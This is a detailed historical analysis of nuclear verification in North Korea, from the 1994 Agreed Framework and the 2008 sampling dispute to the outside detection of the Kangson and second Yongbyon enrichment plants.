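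State Department officials told GAO that these problems were not central, because the programme was still frozen. That was a fair view of new plutonium production at Yongbyon. Secretly running the mixer-settlers, for instance, would have achieved little without used fuel, which was under seal. The missing graphite was a more serious gap, since no seal at Yongbyon could reveal a reactor built elsewhere. The waste tanks and the unmeasured fuel mattered because they held evidence of what North Korea had done before the freeze, and some of that evidence was disappearing.

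### Evidence that would not keep

In September 1995 the IAEA gave North Korea a list of the information the country would need to preserve for anyone to be able to verify the 1992 declaration. At talks in Pyongyang the following January, the agency's team warned that without an early agreement any chance of verifying it "might be lost". Blix repeated the warning that October in a letter to the UN Secretary-General, who passed it on to the Security Council.

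Some of the loss was physical. The proportions of radioactive by-products in used fuel show how long a rod was in the reactor and when it came out. Laboratories can measure these by-products from outside the rod, but some decay quickly. Caesium-134, which is commonly used for this, has a half-life of about two years, so a rod unloaded in May 1994 would have had only about 7 per cent of it left by mid-2002. After that, specialists would have to ship rods abroad and cut them up, which is slower and much more expensive. The plutonium lasts for thousands of years, and inspectors could measure it whenever North Korea let them, but once the rods were in cans, the inspectors might have to open the cans.

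North Korea replied that the IAEA was asking for too much, too soon. It said that under the framework, verification would come when a significant portion of the reactor project was complete, and that proposals for preserving information should depend on progress with the deal. It was willing to discuss the facilities inside and outside the freeze, but "other" places would have to wait until "the time comes". These included the suspected waste sites and a pilot plant that had made the small reactor's first fuel. North Korea said it had already dismantled the pilot plant.

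GAO accepted that North Korea's refusal to start verification early was consistent with the framework's time frames. The text required "full cooperation" with monitoring of the freeze but did not mention preserving evidence. American officials argued that the duty to preserve it was implicit. In September 1995, according to NTI, the United States had rejected the IAEA's request to verify North Korea's nuclear history before the fuel went into storage. It called the request "not implementable" and preferred to wait four or five years. By December 1996, however, the State Department was instructing its delegates to press North Korea on preservation.

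North Korea's argument was stronger for the fuel than for the tanks. Measuring the rods would have immediately given the IAEA some of the information about the past that North Korea had bargained for the right to withhold. A gauge to detect tampering with the waste would have revealed much less. North Korea's refusal to allow one is hard to explain by the schedule alone, especially as it said it would eventually produce the evidence. A clause requiring it to leave the waste undisturbed and accept instruments on the tanks could have provided this safeguard without requiring earlier inspections.

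### Both sides fall behind

The Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), a consortium that the United States, South Korea and Japan set up in March 1995, was responsible for supplying the oil and the reactors. It was short of money from the start. The Clinton administration expected the oil to cost about $50 million a year but, facing opposition in Congress, capped its contribution to KEDO at $30 million. It hoped other countries would make up the difference, but they did not give enough. By June 1997, KEDO had bought less than a fifth of the oil due by that October. At a 1998 U.S. Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 105-652*), the chairman complained that KEDO was $47 million in debt and behind on deliveries, and that North Korea had responded by starting maintenance work at its reprocessing plant.

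Jones (1999), in *Heavy Fuel Oil Delivered to North Korea Under the Agreed Framework*, told Congress that North Korea had received 1.9 million of the about 2 million tons of oil scheduled by the end of July 1999. KEDO put flow meters in the seven plants that burned the oil, to check that none went to the army or to buyers abroad. The meters often failed because North Korea's electricity supply was unsteady. At the plant that used the most oil, they were out for more than three months in early 1999, while reported consumption rose sharply. The State Department thought that perhaps 5 per cent of the oil had gone to unauthorised uses, which was probably too little to threaten the deal.

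The reactors fell much further behind. The framework had aimed for a supply contract within six months, but KEDO and North Korea did not sign one until December 1995, partly because North Korea objected to calling the reactors South Korean. Workers broke ground in August 1997. Suspicions about an underground site at Kumchang-ri delayed the project again in early 1999, and builders did not pour concrete for the first reactor until 7 August 2002. By then, the key components were expected in mid-2005, two years after the target date for finishing the reactors.

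Each delay gave North Korea a reason to postpone inspection. In March 1998 it stopped inspectors from taking samples of nuclear waste, citing slow progress on the framework, and the next month it suspended the packing of the used fuel. The United States completed the packing only in April 2000. It had also fallen short on its political commitments. The liaison offices never opened, and the United States lifted only a few sanctions in January 1995, then waited until September 1999 to announce broader sanctions relief.

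In September 2000 the IAEA estimated that it would need three to four years to check the 1992 declaration, even with full cooperation. To finish by mid-2005, it would have had to start between mid-2001 and mid-2002. In May 2001 it suggested beginning with a laboratory that made isotopes and with the plutonium in the cans, but North Korea would not discuss a programme of work. North Korea could still say that no significant portion of the reactors existed, and it wanted compensation for the electricity lost through the delays. The negotiators had made compliance a condition for delivering the components without allowing for the time needed to verify it. If North Korea waited until the buildings were ready, as the agreement allowed, the half-built reactors might stand idle for years while inspectors worked.

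In the spring of 2002, US and South Korean officials were still discussing how to start inspections. North Korea was reluctant, partly because President George W. Bush had called it part of an "axis of evil" that January and partly because it doubted that the Americans would finish the reactors.

### The end of the freeze

The framework ended in a dispute over uranium enrichment, which its text does not mention. North Korea had promised to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment facilities, and Gallucci told Congress in December 1994 that Washington would treat an enrichment programme as a breach. Aoki gives two explanations for leaving enrichment out of the framework. Gallucci recalled a colleague's warning that raising the subject might wreck the talks, when the plutonium programme was the urgent threat. Robert Carlin, a former US intelligence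 analyst, said the Americans wanted to avoid anything they could not verify. Gallucci did not remember making that choice deliberately, though he agreed verification would have been difficult.

In early October 2002 James Kelly, a US assistant secretary of state, told officials in Pyongyang that the United States knew of an enrichment programme. Kang Sok Ju, who had signed the framework for North Korea, gave a reply that the Americans took as an admission. North Korea later denied having made one. On 14 November KEDO's board, at American urging, decided to suspend the oil deliveries, starting in December.

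The IAEA wrote to North Korea twice in October to ask about the reports, without success. On 12 December North Korea announced that it was lifting the freeze because the oil had stopped, and asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras. Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix, proposed an orderly switch from monitoring the freeze to applying normal safeguards. The reactor could run again under that arrangement, but inspectors would keep watching the nuclear material. North Korea answered that the freeze came from its agreement with the United States and was not a matter for the IAEA.

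The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) records what followed. On 21 December inspectors reported that North Korean staff had cut most of the seals at the small reactor and disabled equipment there. The next day the staff cut the seals and disabled the cameras at the pond that held the 8,000 rods. They moved on to the fuel plant on the 23rd, and by the 24th they had finished at the Radiochemical Laboratory. On 27 December North Korea told the inspectors to leave because there was no longer a freeze to monitor, and the last two left on the 31st. The IAEA says these inspectors took the cut seals with them.

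The monitoring gave prompt warning. Outsiders knew within about a day which seals were broken, and North Korea had announced its intentions well before that. But North Korea still had the fuel, a plant that could reprocess it, and machines it had kept in working order. Under the framework, the fuel would have started to leave the country only when the key reactor components began to arrive.

North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect on 11 January 2003. It counted the notice it had given in 1993 towards the required three months and argued that only one day remained. The treaty's members have never issued an agreed statement on whether this was valid. In February the IAEA's Board referred the case to the Security Council again, and in April the Council expressed its "concern". KEDO formally ended the reactor project on 31 May 2006.

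## Why did later talks fail over inspections?

The Six-Party talks opened in Beijing in August 2003. In a joint statement in September 2005, North Korea promised to abandon all its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes, and the six governments agreed to proceed in stages, on the principle of "action for action". The talks then stalled for more than a year, largely because the US Treasury had acted against a bank in Macao that held North Korean accounts. In October 2006 North Korea carried out its first nuclear test. Negotiations resumed soon afterwards and in 2007 produced two agreements that set out specific steps for carrying out the joint statement.

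### Shutdown, disablement, dismantlement

The February 2007 agreement gave North Korea 60 days to shut and seal its main facilities at Yongbyon, but North Korea took about five months. On 14 July, IAEA inspectors, who had returned for the first time since 2002, confirmed that five facilities had shut down, according to Insook Kim's *The Six-Party Talks and President Obama's North Korea Policy*.

A short second agreement followed on 3 October. According to Xinhua's *Full text of joint document of the second session* (2007), by the end of the year North Korea would disable the small reactor, the reprocessing plant and the fuel plant at Yongbyon, and provide "a complete and correct declaration of all its nuclear programs". It would receive fuel oil and other aid worth up to a million tons of oil in all. The United States restated its commitment to begin removing North Korea from its list of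 state sponsors of terrorism, and said it would act in parallel with North Korea. The governments left dismantlement to a third phase, whose terms they never agreed on.

Disablement went further than the 1994 freeze. It consisted of 11 steps, such as unloading the reactor's fuel, removing the machinery that drives its control rods and bending fresh fuel rods to make them unusable. The aim was to make restarting the plants take at least a year.

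The October text required disablement to be verifiable and named verifiable denuclearization as the final goal. But it did not provide for anyone to check the declaration, and nothing in the second phase was conditional on a verification protocol (an agreed set of inspection rules).

### The June declaration

North Korea missed the year-end deadline. It said it had already told the Americans in November 2007 what the declaration would contain. Shin Yon Kim's *The Torturous Dilemma* reports that this version listed about 30 kilograms of plutonium but did not mention enrichment or the reactor that, according to US intelligence, North Korea had helped Syria build. Christopher Hill, the chief US negotiator, said that "a partial declaration is really no declaration at all", according to Sigal's *DPRK (North Korea) Chronology for 2008*.

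In April 2008 Hill accepted something close to a partial declaration, in which North Korea would formally declare only its plutonium programme. In a separate, confidential paper it would "acknowledge" American concerns about enrichment and exports, although US technicians had found traces of enriched uranium on aluminium tubes North Korea had supplied. This kept the talks going, but the formal declaration would not cover "all its nuclear programs", so finding out about the rest depended largely on verification.

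In May North Korea handed over more than 18,000 pages of operating records from Yongbyon. The records reportedly described reprocessing campaigns in 1990, 2003 and 2005. North Korea submitted its declaration, about 60 pages long, on 26 June.

Published accounts differ on how much plutonium North Korea declared. *North Korea Hedges on Nuclear Sampling* (Crail) reports that it declared about 37 kilograms produced. Shin Yon Kim reports 38 kilograms extracted, including 26 in weapons and 2 used in the 2006 test, while Insook Kim reports a stockpile of 30.8 kilograms. The higher figures may include plutonium in used fuel that the plant had not yet separated, though none of these sources confirms this. American estimates ran up to 50 kilograms, and the 13-kilogram difference from 37 is enough for about one and a half bombs by the IAEA's planning figure. But *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (Nikitin,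 2010) gives an outside estimate of 30 to 50 kilograms of separated plutonium, so the declared amount could have been accurate.

The day after the declaration, North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of invited journalists. The agreement had not required the demolition, and North Korea billed the United States $2.5 million for it.

### Washington changes the order

President Bush notified Congress on 26 June that he intended to take North Korea off the terrorism list, which he could do after 45 days. But his secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, had said in a speech on 18 June that Washington would first judge how well North Korea was cooperating with verification. She acknowledged that the United States had decided to "move up issues that were to be taken up in phase three". Sigal, in *For North Korea, Verifying Requires Reconciling*, treats this remark as an admission that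 Washington had changed the terms.

On 12 July the six governments agreed on principles for verification. Experts from the six countries would visit facilities, review documents and interview technical staff, and could use other measures if all six agreed. The IAEA would provide "consultancy and assistance" when necessary. North Korea would complete disablement by the end of October, while the United States and Russia completed their oil deliveries.

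At about the same time, the United States gave North Korea a four-page draft protocol that went much further. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2009* (2009) reproduces the text. The draft would have given inspectors "full access upon request to any site, facility or location", whether or not North Korea had declared it. They could take samples of nuclear material, equipment, waste and the surroundings, stay as long as they thought necessary, and return to settle discrepancies. North Korea called these terms coercive. China and Russia also had strong reservations about how intrusive they were.

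The 45 days ended on 11 August, and Washington had not delisted North Korea. North Korea stopped disablement on 14 August, and on 26 August it accused Washington of breaking the October agreement by failing to act "within the fixed date". It also demanded that verification cover South Korea, to show that no American nuclear weapons had returned there. In late September it removed IAEA seals and cameras and barred inspectors from the reprocessing plant. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, estimated that North Korea could resume reprocessing within about a month.

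North Korea was right that the October 2007 text did not require a protocol. Its claim about the date was weaker, because the text set no date for the delisting and the State Department said the 45 days were a legal minimum rather than a deadline. Washington could also argue that it had been promised a complete and correct declaration, and that nobody could tell without checking whether it had received one. But American negotiators already knew this when they agreed to a sequence that put the declaration in one phase and left its verification out.

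### Two versions of one understanding

Hill went to Pyongyang on 1 October to save the agreement. On 11 October the State Department announced that he had succeeded, and Rice took North Korea off the terrorism list the same day. The department published a summary, *U.S.-North Korea Understandings on Verification* (2008), but not the agreement itself. On 12 November North Korea's foreign ministry gave its own account, which differed from the summary on almost every important point.

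| | US draft, July 2008 | Washington's account, October | North Korea's account, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | Any site "upon request" | All declared facilities; undeclared sites by "mutual consent" | Yongbyon only |
| Methods | Visits, records, interviews and sampling | "Scientific procedures, including sampling and forensic activities" | Visits, documents and interviews |
| Subject | Plutonium, enrichment, weapons and exports | Plutonium, and any enrichment or exports | The Yongbyon facilities due for abandonment |
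| Start | Prompt access, with no link to aid | Once the six governments had adopted a protocol | After the other parties had delivered all the promised aid |

Even by the American account, the deal gave inspectors weaker access than the July draft, because "mutual consent" let North Korea refuse a visit to any site it had not declared. At the October press conference, a reporter asked whether this gave North Korea a veto over visits to military sites and the nuclear test site. Paula DeSutter, the State Department's head of verification, replied that inspectors always depend on the host for transport and escorts, and that a right to go "anytime, anywhere" gives a false sense of security (U.S. Department of State's *Briefing on North Korea With Special Envoy for the Six-Party Talks* (2008)).

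She was right about the practicalities, as North Korea had shown in 1993 by refusing a special inspection. But because the IAEA had a legal right to inspect, that refusal was at least a breach. Under mutual consent, North Korea could turn down every request without breaking the agreement. Klingner (2008), in *North Korea Nuclear Verification*, pointed out that earlier arms control treaties had stronger provisions for suspect sites.

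In its November statement, North Korea called sampling a "house-search" and an infringement of sovereignty. It said that asking for "even one more letter" beyond the written agreement was unacceptable between two countries still in a state of war. It also argued that ordinary international standards did not apply to it because it had left the NPT and then tested a nuclear weapon.

### Why the Americans wanted samples

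The methods North Korea accepted relied heavily on what its own staff had written or would say. Inspectors could compare the records with each other and question the people who kept them, but a consistent set of false records might pass both checks. Samples would provide separate evidence, as the waste and glove-box samples had in 1992. Hecker thought sampling the main facilities, together with documents and access to scientists, would give "a high degree of confidence" about how much plutonium North Korea had made.

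The July draft also included a request for graphite from the core of the small reactor. Operators replace a reactor's fuel, but the graphite can stay in for the reactor's whole life. Neutrons gradually change the trace elements in the graphite, so a laboratory can use a sample to estimate the reactor's total output, and from that the total plutonium, without relying on the logbooks. Inspectors could then have compared that total with the fuel North Korea said it had used. This might have helped settle the old question of whether operators had replaced fuel during the 1989 shutdown.

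Samples had to leave the country to be of much use. DeSutter planned to send them to an American air force laboratory for analysis that she said nobody could do on site. When reporters noticed that the published summary was vague about whether samples could leave, she told them, "They have agreed to the removal of samples."

Sampling at Yongbyon could have shown whether the plutonium figure was plausible, but it was unlikely to reveal an enrichment plant elsewhere. To find one, inspectors needed access to undeclared sites, which North Korea could veto even under the American version of the agreement.

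### An agreement without a text

The October understanding was partly written and partly oral, and sampling was in the oral part. According to news reports in Sigal's chronology, Hill recorded the promise in a memorandum to Rice and, before the delisting, sent North Korea's mission at the United Nations a summary of what he thought the two sides had agreed. North Korean officials did not object to the summary, but they would not commit to it in writing. Even the document the two sides had written together was unsigned.

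North Korea may well have agreed to some form of sampling. Crail noted that the November statement dealt only with the written agreement and did not rule out an oral one. Sigal believes that Kim Kye Gwan, Hill's counterpart, accepted environmental and waste samples at the three Yongbyon facilities. On 5 December Hill said that the North Koreans had reaffirmed what they had agreed in Pyongyang, and that the question was how much they would "put on paper in advance". Perhaps Kim had agreed to sampling in the dismantlement phase and Hill had reported it as a commitment for the current phase, in which case both could have been honest. Taro Aso, Japan's prime minister, suspected something similar in October, when he said that each side had agreed to its own, slightly different idea of the deal.

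An oral promise was a poor basis for inspections. Inspectors at a plant need to know which rooms they can enter, what they can take away and when. Hill's notes could not settle these questions because they recorded only an American understanding. The other four governments were supposed to adopt and guarantee the deal, but Asian diplomats said Washington had told them little about the oral commitments, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., NK Agree on Draft Verification Plan*. A written text would have exposed the disagreement before the United States took North Korea off its terrorism list, though it would not have guaranteed access.

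US officials took the risk because North Korea was restoring its reprocessing plant and they feared another nuclear test in the last months of Bush's presidency. They also played down the concession. When asked in December what leverage remained, the State Department's spokesman said that the delisting had not changed North Korea's ability to trade with the United States "one iota", since many other sanctions still applied. That was a reasonable defence of the concession, but it also meant that relisting North Korea would have done little to enforce the promise.

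### The December meeting

Negotiators met in Beijing from 8 to 11 December to turn the understanding into a protocol. North Korea held that sampling could wait until the dismantlement phase. The Korea Times (2008) reported that one compromise under discussion was a deliberately vague main document with a secret second paper on sampling. China's drafts left out the word "sampling" and referred instead to "scientific verification procedures" and "international standards". Hill said that most delegations were willing to work with the Chinese text but that North Korea was not.

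Rice said afterwards that the two sides had agreed on about 80 per cent of a protocol. They had not agreed on sampling, which was the best way to test the rest.

The five other governments then split over the oil. The State Department announced that deliveries would stop without progress on verification. Russia said it was "surprised" by this, and both it and China said they would continue deliveries. The Arms Control Association's *Six-Party Talks Stall Over Sampling* points out that the United States had no shipments left to withhold, because it had just finished delivering its own 200,000 tons. Japan had never sent its share because of an unresolved dispute over Japanese citizens North Korea had abducted. By January 2009 North Korea had received about 60 per cent of the promised aid and completed eight of the 11 disablement steps.

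North Korea had slowed the remaining work to match. Its workers were unloading 80 fuel rods a day from the reactor in early 2008, but only 15 a day by November. At that rate, the last 3,000 rods would take 200 days. The July draft allowed graphite sampling only after the reactor was empty, so the slowdown would also have delayed one of the best checks on the plutonium figure.

### Proof as a condition, proof as a concession

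Choson Sinbo, a newspaper in Japan that often reflects North Korean policy, explained the refusal after the December meeting. It described sampling as "providing clues for understanding the truth of the nuclear program". It argued that North Korea should not have to allow sampling when the United States had taken only a first step by removing North Korea from a list.

The Americans thought the declaration was worth rewarding only if they could verify it. If they rewarded an unchecked list, North Korea could collect the benefits and keep whatever it had left off. North Korea saw information about its stockpile as valuable in itself. An enemy that knew how much plutonium North Korea had could estimate how many bombs it had, and North Korea could not take that knowledge back if relations soured. It therefore treated verification as a part of disarmament, to be offered at a later stage in return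 for separate concessions.

Some outsiders expected a deal on sampling. Gary Samore, a former White House official, predicted in November that North Korea would allow it "if the price is right". Sigal, who favours engagement, thinks North Korea wanted an end to American hostility, and argues that it accepted verification when it saw progress towards that and resisted when it did not. The 2008 record partly supports him, since disablement resumed within days of the delisting. But the delisting did not secure sampling, and North Korea gave a narrower account of what it had agreed to afterwards. Its negotiators could reply that they had already earned the delisting with the June declaration, and that Washington was demanding a further concession for the same reward.

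### Expulsion in 2009 and the deal of 2012

On 5 April 2009 North Korea launched a long-range rocket, which it said was carrying a satellite. The UN Security Council condemned the launch on the 13th. The next day North Korea announced that it was leaving the Six-Party talks and restoring its nuclear plants, and it told the IAEA's inspectors to go. They had left by the 16th. American monitors at Yongbyon had to leave as well.

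North Korea cited the Council's condemnation as its reason for the expulsion, while Sigal presents it as retaliation for the suspension of energy aid. The aid dispute had certainly left North Korea with less to lose, but China and Russia had said they would keep delivering their share. North Korea tested a second nuclear device on 25 May and announced in November that it had finished reprocessing the 8,000 fuel rods. Unloading those rods had been one of the disablement steps, so the agreement had helped to make the fuel available for producing more plutonium.

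The deal of 29 February 2012 was smaller. North Korea would suspend nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and enrichment at Yongbyon, and inspectors would return to monitor the suspension there. The United States would provide 240,000 tons of food aid. The two governments issued separate statements instead of a joint text, and neither statement mentioned satellite launches. American officials said they had warned North Korea during the talks that such a launch would end the deal. In March North Korea announced one anyway, arguing that a satellite launcher was not a missile. The rocket failed on 13 April, and the United States withdrew the food aid. The inspectors had not yet returned. As in 2008, the United States relied on something its negotiators had said that was not in the published terms.

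### What Yongbyon was worth in Hanoi

When Kim Jong Un and President Trump met in Hanoi in February 2019, North Korea offered to close Yongbyon for good. The two leaders left without a deal, and the two sides disagreed about what North Korea had asked for in return. Trump said it had wanted sanctions lifted "in their entirety" for giving up only part of its programme, so he "had to walk away". North Korea's foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, said it had asked for relief from only five of 11 sets of UN sanctions, according to WNYC's *In Rare News Conference, North Korea Offers Its Own Version* (2019).

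These accounts are closer than they sound. North Korea could truthfully call its request partial because it covered only five of the 11 sets of sanctions. But those five did most of the economic damage, so Trump could fairly say that lifting them would remove most of the pressure. The five dated from 2016 and 2017, when the Security Council moved from mainly targeting weapons programmes to restricting coal, textiles, seafood and fuel.

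In exchange, North Korea offered to dismantle all the plutonium and uranium facilities at Yongbyon in the presence of American experts, its vice foreign minister, Choe Son Hui, said in remarks translated by the Korea Policy Institute. Ri said that it would also permanently halt nuclear and missile tests, but that the Americans had insisted on "one more" measure. Neither side published that demand, but after the summit Trump referred to a second enrichment plant that North Korea had not disclosed. A State Department official said that Trump had challenged Kim to "go all in". The Arms Control Association's *Hanoi Summit Ends Abruptly* (2019) suggested that this may have been an attempt to include facilities outside Yongbyon.

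American experts could have watched North Korea demolish every building at Yongbyon without learning what existed elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *The February 2019 Trump-Kim Hanoi Summit* lists, as another possible sticking point, whether and when North Korea would declare its plutonium, enriched uranium, warheads and other facilities. Without such a declaration, the United States could only estimate how much of its nuclear programme North Korea was offering to give up.

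## How well did outsiders find undeclared sites?

North Korea never gave anyone a full list of its facilities, so other governments had to find them. They relied mainly on national technical means (satellites, intercepts and other monitoring that a state can do from outside a country without its permission). Independent analysts later did some of the same work with commercial satellite photographs. Over three decades, these efforts produced one expensive false alarm and several discoveries, most of them late. This record leaves out any plants that nobody noticed, so the true performance is probably worse than it suggests.

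### Empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In 1989 satellite photographs showed tunnels and pipelines under construction at Kumchang-ri, in the country's north-west. American suspicions grew when it emerged that the military crew digging there had also built Yongbyon, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. The crew had removed enough soil for a reactor or a reprocessing plant, and nearby dams could have supplied cooling water.

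The suspicion about Kumchang-ri became public in August 1998, the same month North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* reports that Congress threatened to stop funding the Agreed Framework, and that the Clinton administration said inspecting the site was essential to saving the agreement. But Kumchang-ri was not among the five facilities under the freeze, so the United States had to bargain for a visit.

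North Korean officials said the site was for storing food and asked for $300 million to let the Americans in. In March 1999 they dropped that demand. The United States agreed to a pilot potato-growing programme and continued its food aid, which it insisted was purely humanitarian. NTI values the 600,000 tons of food that North Korea received at about $300 million, the same sum North Korea had first asked for. Much of the food would probably have come anyway, since the United States had already given 500,000 tons in 1998, though the matching sums make the aid look like a disguised fee.

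Fourteen Americans visited the site from 20 to 22 May 1999. They could measure and film every underground area, according to a State Department statement in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). They criss-crossed the tunnels several times at their own pace. Almost all the tunnels were still bare rock, and the team saw no sign that anyone had installed equipment or concealed part of the complex. A second team found no changes in May 2000, according to the *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

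Satellite images had shown more vehicles and people at the site before the first visit, and sceptics suggested that North Korea had moved equipment out. It had time to do so, since the visit came nine months after the suspicion became public. But removing a reactor or a reprocessing line would probably have left foundations or pipework behind. The State Department's spokesman said construction had not reached the stage of installing such equipment.

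That answer led to another objection, that North Korea could still turn the tunnels into a nuclear plant later. The March agreement dealt with this by letting the United States ask for another visit each year, but only while the agreement lasted.

The visits showed that there was no nuclear plant in the tunnels in May 1999 or May 2000, but not what the tunnels were for, and NTI still lists the site's status as unknown. They also revealed nothing about the rest of the country, where North Korea was working on enrichment at the time. Still, finding no plant helped the Clinton administration meet the conditions that Congress had set for funding KEDO, the consortium building North Korea's new reactors.

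### Enrichment: early suspicion, late proof

The evidence behind the American accusation of October 2002 came largely from North Korea's purchases. A country building centrifuges needs vacuum equipment, strong metals and precisely made parts, and usually has to buy some of them abroad. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, reports in *North Korea's Long Path to Uranium Enrichment Capacity* (2020) that North Korea bought vacuum equipment from European companies in the late 1980s. Pakistan supplied about two dozen centrifuges after 1997, though accounts of the delivery date range from the late 1990s to 2002. Albright identified further purchases, from around 2002 and 2003, that could have been enough for 8,000 to 12,000 more centrifuges.

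Purchases are better evidence that a country wants a plant than that it has a working one, because parts can sit in a warehouse and engineers may fail to make them work. Heinonen also found no evidence that North Korea had bought maraging steel, the very strong alloy used for the rotors of the Pakistani design it was copying. He estimated that North Korea could have had a demonstration plant by 2005 at the earliest.

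In December 2004 the journalist Selig Harrison argued in *Foreign Affairs* that US assessments had exaggerated the scale of the programme and blurred the distinction between weapons-grade uranium and less enriched kinds. Early in 2007 two senior US officials, Joseph DeTrani and Christopher Hill, gave testimony that the analyst Jeffrey Lewis took as an admission that the intelligence was sketchy. His post, "The Incredible Shrinking HEU Program" (HEU is highly enriched uranium), is listed in Arms Control Wonk's *North Korea's uranium*.

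Traces of enriched uranium on North Korea's aluminium tubes became known in 2007, and in 2008, according to press reports, US technicians found more on the operating records from Yongbyon. The traces showed that these objects had been near enriched uranium, but not that North Korea had enriched it. The particles might, for instance, have arrived on Pakistani equipment.

North Korea disclosed its uranium enrichment program itself. In April 2009, the month it expelled the inspectors, it announced that it would start making its own reactor fuel, and by September it claimed success in experimental enrichment. In November 2010 it showed a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon to a visiting American group led by Siegfried Hecker. The North Koreans said that they had begun building the hall in April 2009 and that it made low-enriched uranium for a power reactor.

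The hall was inside the fuel plant, where IAEA inspectors had monitored the shutdown until they left. If the hosts were right about the date, the inspectors missed nothing there. But 19 months was a very short time to fill a hall with centrifuges. Heinonen's rule of thumb is that an experienced developer needs three years of testing, then up to two more to build a plant of 1,000 to 2,000 machines. North Korea had presumably done the earlier work somewhere else, and Heinonen says the location of that research site remains unknown.

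The 2002 accusation was therefore right that a programme existed, but outsiders could confirm this only eight years later, after North Korea invited them in. Even then, they could not say how large the programme was or whether the plant at Yongbyon was the only one.

### Heat, steam and a quiet building

A reactor gives off so much heat that satellite images often show whether it is running. In December 2023, they showed melted river ice and steam beside a new reactor at Yongbyon. The IAEA concluded in *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) that warm water was coming out and that the reactor had started up. At the older reactor next to it, the agency counted eleven shutdowns of a few days each in about a year, and a longer one of up to 26 days.

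Centrifuge plants show far fewer outward signs. The uranium arrives as a compound in steel cylinders, and a plant the size of Kangson, near Pyongyang, would need perhaps 40 to 60 cylinder transfers a year, or about one a week. A satellite would have to pass over at the right moment to capture one. Even then the image might not show the transfer, because trucks could apparently drive into Kangson's main hall, as The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018) noted.

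Outsiders still have some clues to look for. Large centrifuge plants usually have visible cooling units, because centrifuges need a steady temperature. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2020) inferred from running cooling units and regular traffic that the hall at Yongbyon was probably producing enriched uranium. But the agency already knew what was in that building, and at an unfamiliar site the same clues would fit many kinds of factory.

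### The argument over Kangson

Construction at Kangson began in 2001, and the main building looked complete from outside by January 2003. US intelligence agencies watched it for more than a decade before researchers at the Middlebury Institute publicly identified it as an enrichment plant in July 2018. The researchers pointed to a single large hall, a long perimeter wall, and snow that melted on the roof, which implied year-round heat inside. A US government source also told them that this was the site the intelligence agencies called Kangson.

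38 North's *Much Ado About Kangson* (2018) argued that the site's setting, above all its location, suggested a use other than enrichment. Heinonen made the most detailed case against enrichment in 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020). He saw no air conditioning units like those at Yongbyon or at Kahuta, the Pakistani plant that used the same type of centrifuge. Governments monitoring the site had told a UN panel that they had not seen any cylinder transfers. The windows suggested an upper floor, which Heinonen thought unlikely in an enrichment plant because centrifuges usually stand on concrete pads weighing several hundred kilograms. The hall also seemed too tall. He concluded that Kangson probably made centrifuge parts and that any second enrichment plant was elsewhere.

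These were reasonable objections, and the IAEA was cautious too. In 2020 it said only that Kangson, "if" it was an enrichment plant, would fit the agency's chronology of the programme.

In early 2024, workers added an annex along the back of the main building at Kangson. NK News suggested that it could hold more centrifuges. 38 North's *Construction at North Korea's Kangson Facility* (2024) disagreed because the foundations showed ten rooms of about 11 by 9 metres, which looked more like storerooms, workshops or offices. By late March, tarpaulins covered the work.

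That September, North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un among centrifuges without naming the place. Middlebury analysts and NK Pro matched the photographs to Kangson, as NK Pro's *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024) reports. By June 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, was calling the site "the Kangson enrichment plant". In August 2026 the IAEA reported signs that enrichment had begun in the annex that January, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* (2026).

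So the sceptics were probably wrong about both the main building and the annex. They had judged Kangson by the usual design of enrichment plants, which North Korea may not have followed. Photographs published in 2026 show that a newer plant at Yongbyon has centrifuges on two floors, an arrangement Heinonen had considered unlikely. If Kangson has the same arrangement, that would also explain its tall hall.

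### A second plant at Yongbyon

Analysts found this newer plant much faster, partly because they could compare it with Kangson. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) traces its construction. A grid of holes, which turned out to be pillar foundations, appeared in December 2024. A security wall went up over the winter. By 30 March 2025 the frame was standing, and satellite images briefly showed the floor plan, one large hall surrounded by small rooms. Builders had covered the hall by 10 April.

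Grossi told the IAEA's Board on 9 June that the new building at Yongbyon resembled Kangson. The next day Lewis and Lair (2025), in *A New Enrichment Plant At Yongbyon?*, measured its hall at about 95 by 24 metres. Yongbyon's first two enrichment halls are 93 metres long, as are the original halls at Kahuta, whose director had helped North Korea start its programme. Later photographs also showed cooling units and a power supply similar to Kangson's. But in April 2026 Beyond Parallel's *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026) still called the plant "suspected". It cited Kumchang-ri as a reason not to declare any North Korean site nuclear before outsiders had been inside.

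Two months later Kim visited a new enrichment plant, and state media again did not name its location. Grossi told the Board on 8 June that the interior was consistent with the building at Yongbyon (Davenport 2026, *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*). In August the IAEA identified the building as Yongbyon's second enrichment plant, after comparing the published photographs with satellite images taken during construction.

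The analysts had been right about the building's purpose, but its capacity was harder to judge. In 2025 Lewis and Lair estimated that it could hold 24, 28 or 32 cascades, which are linked groups of centrifuges, depending on the spacing. The middle figure implied 4,592 centrifuges and 85 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. After Kim's visit VERTIC, a London organisation that studies verification, also counted 28 cascades, but with twice as many centrifuges in each, for a total of about 9,184 and an output of around 160 kilograms a year, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC*.

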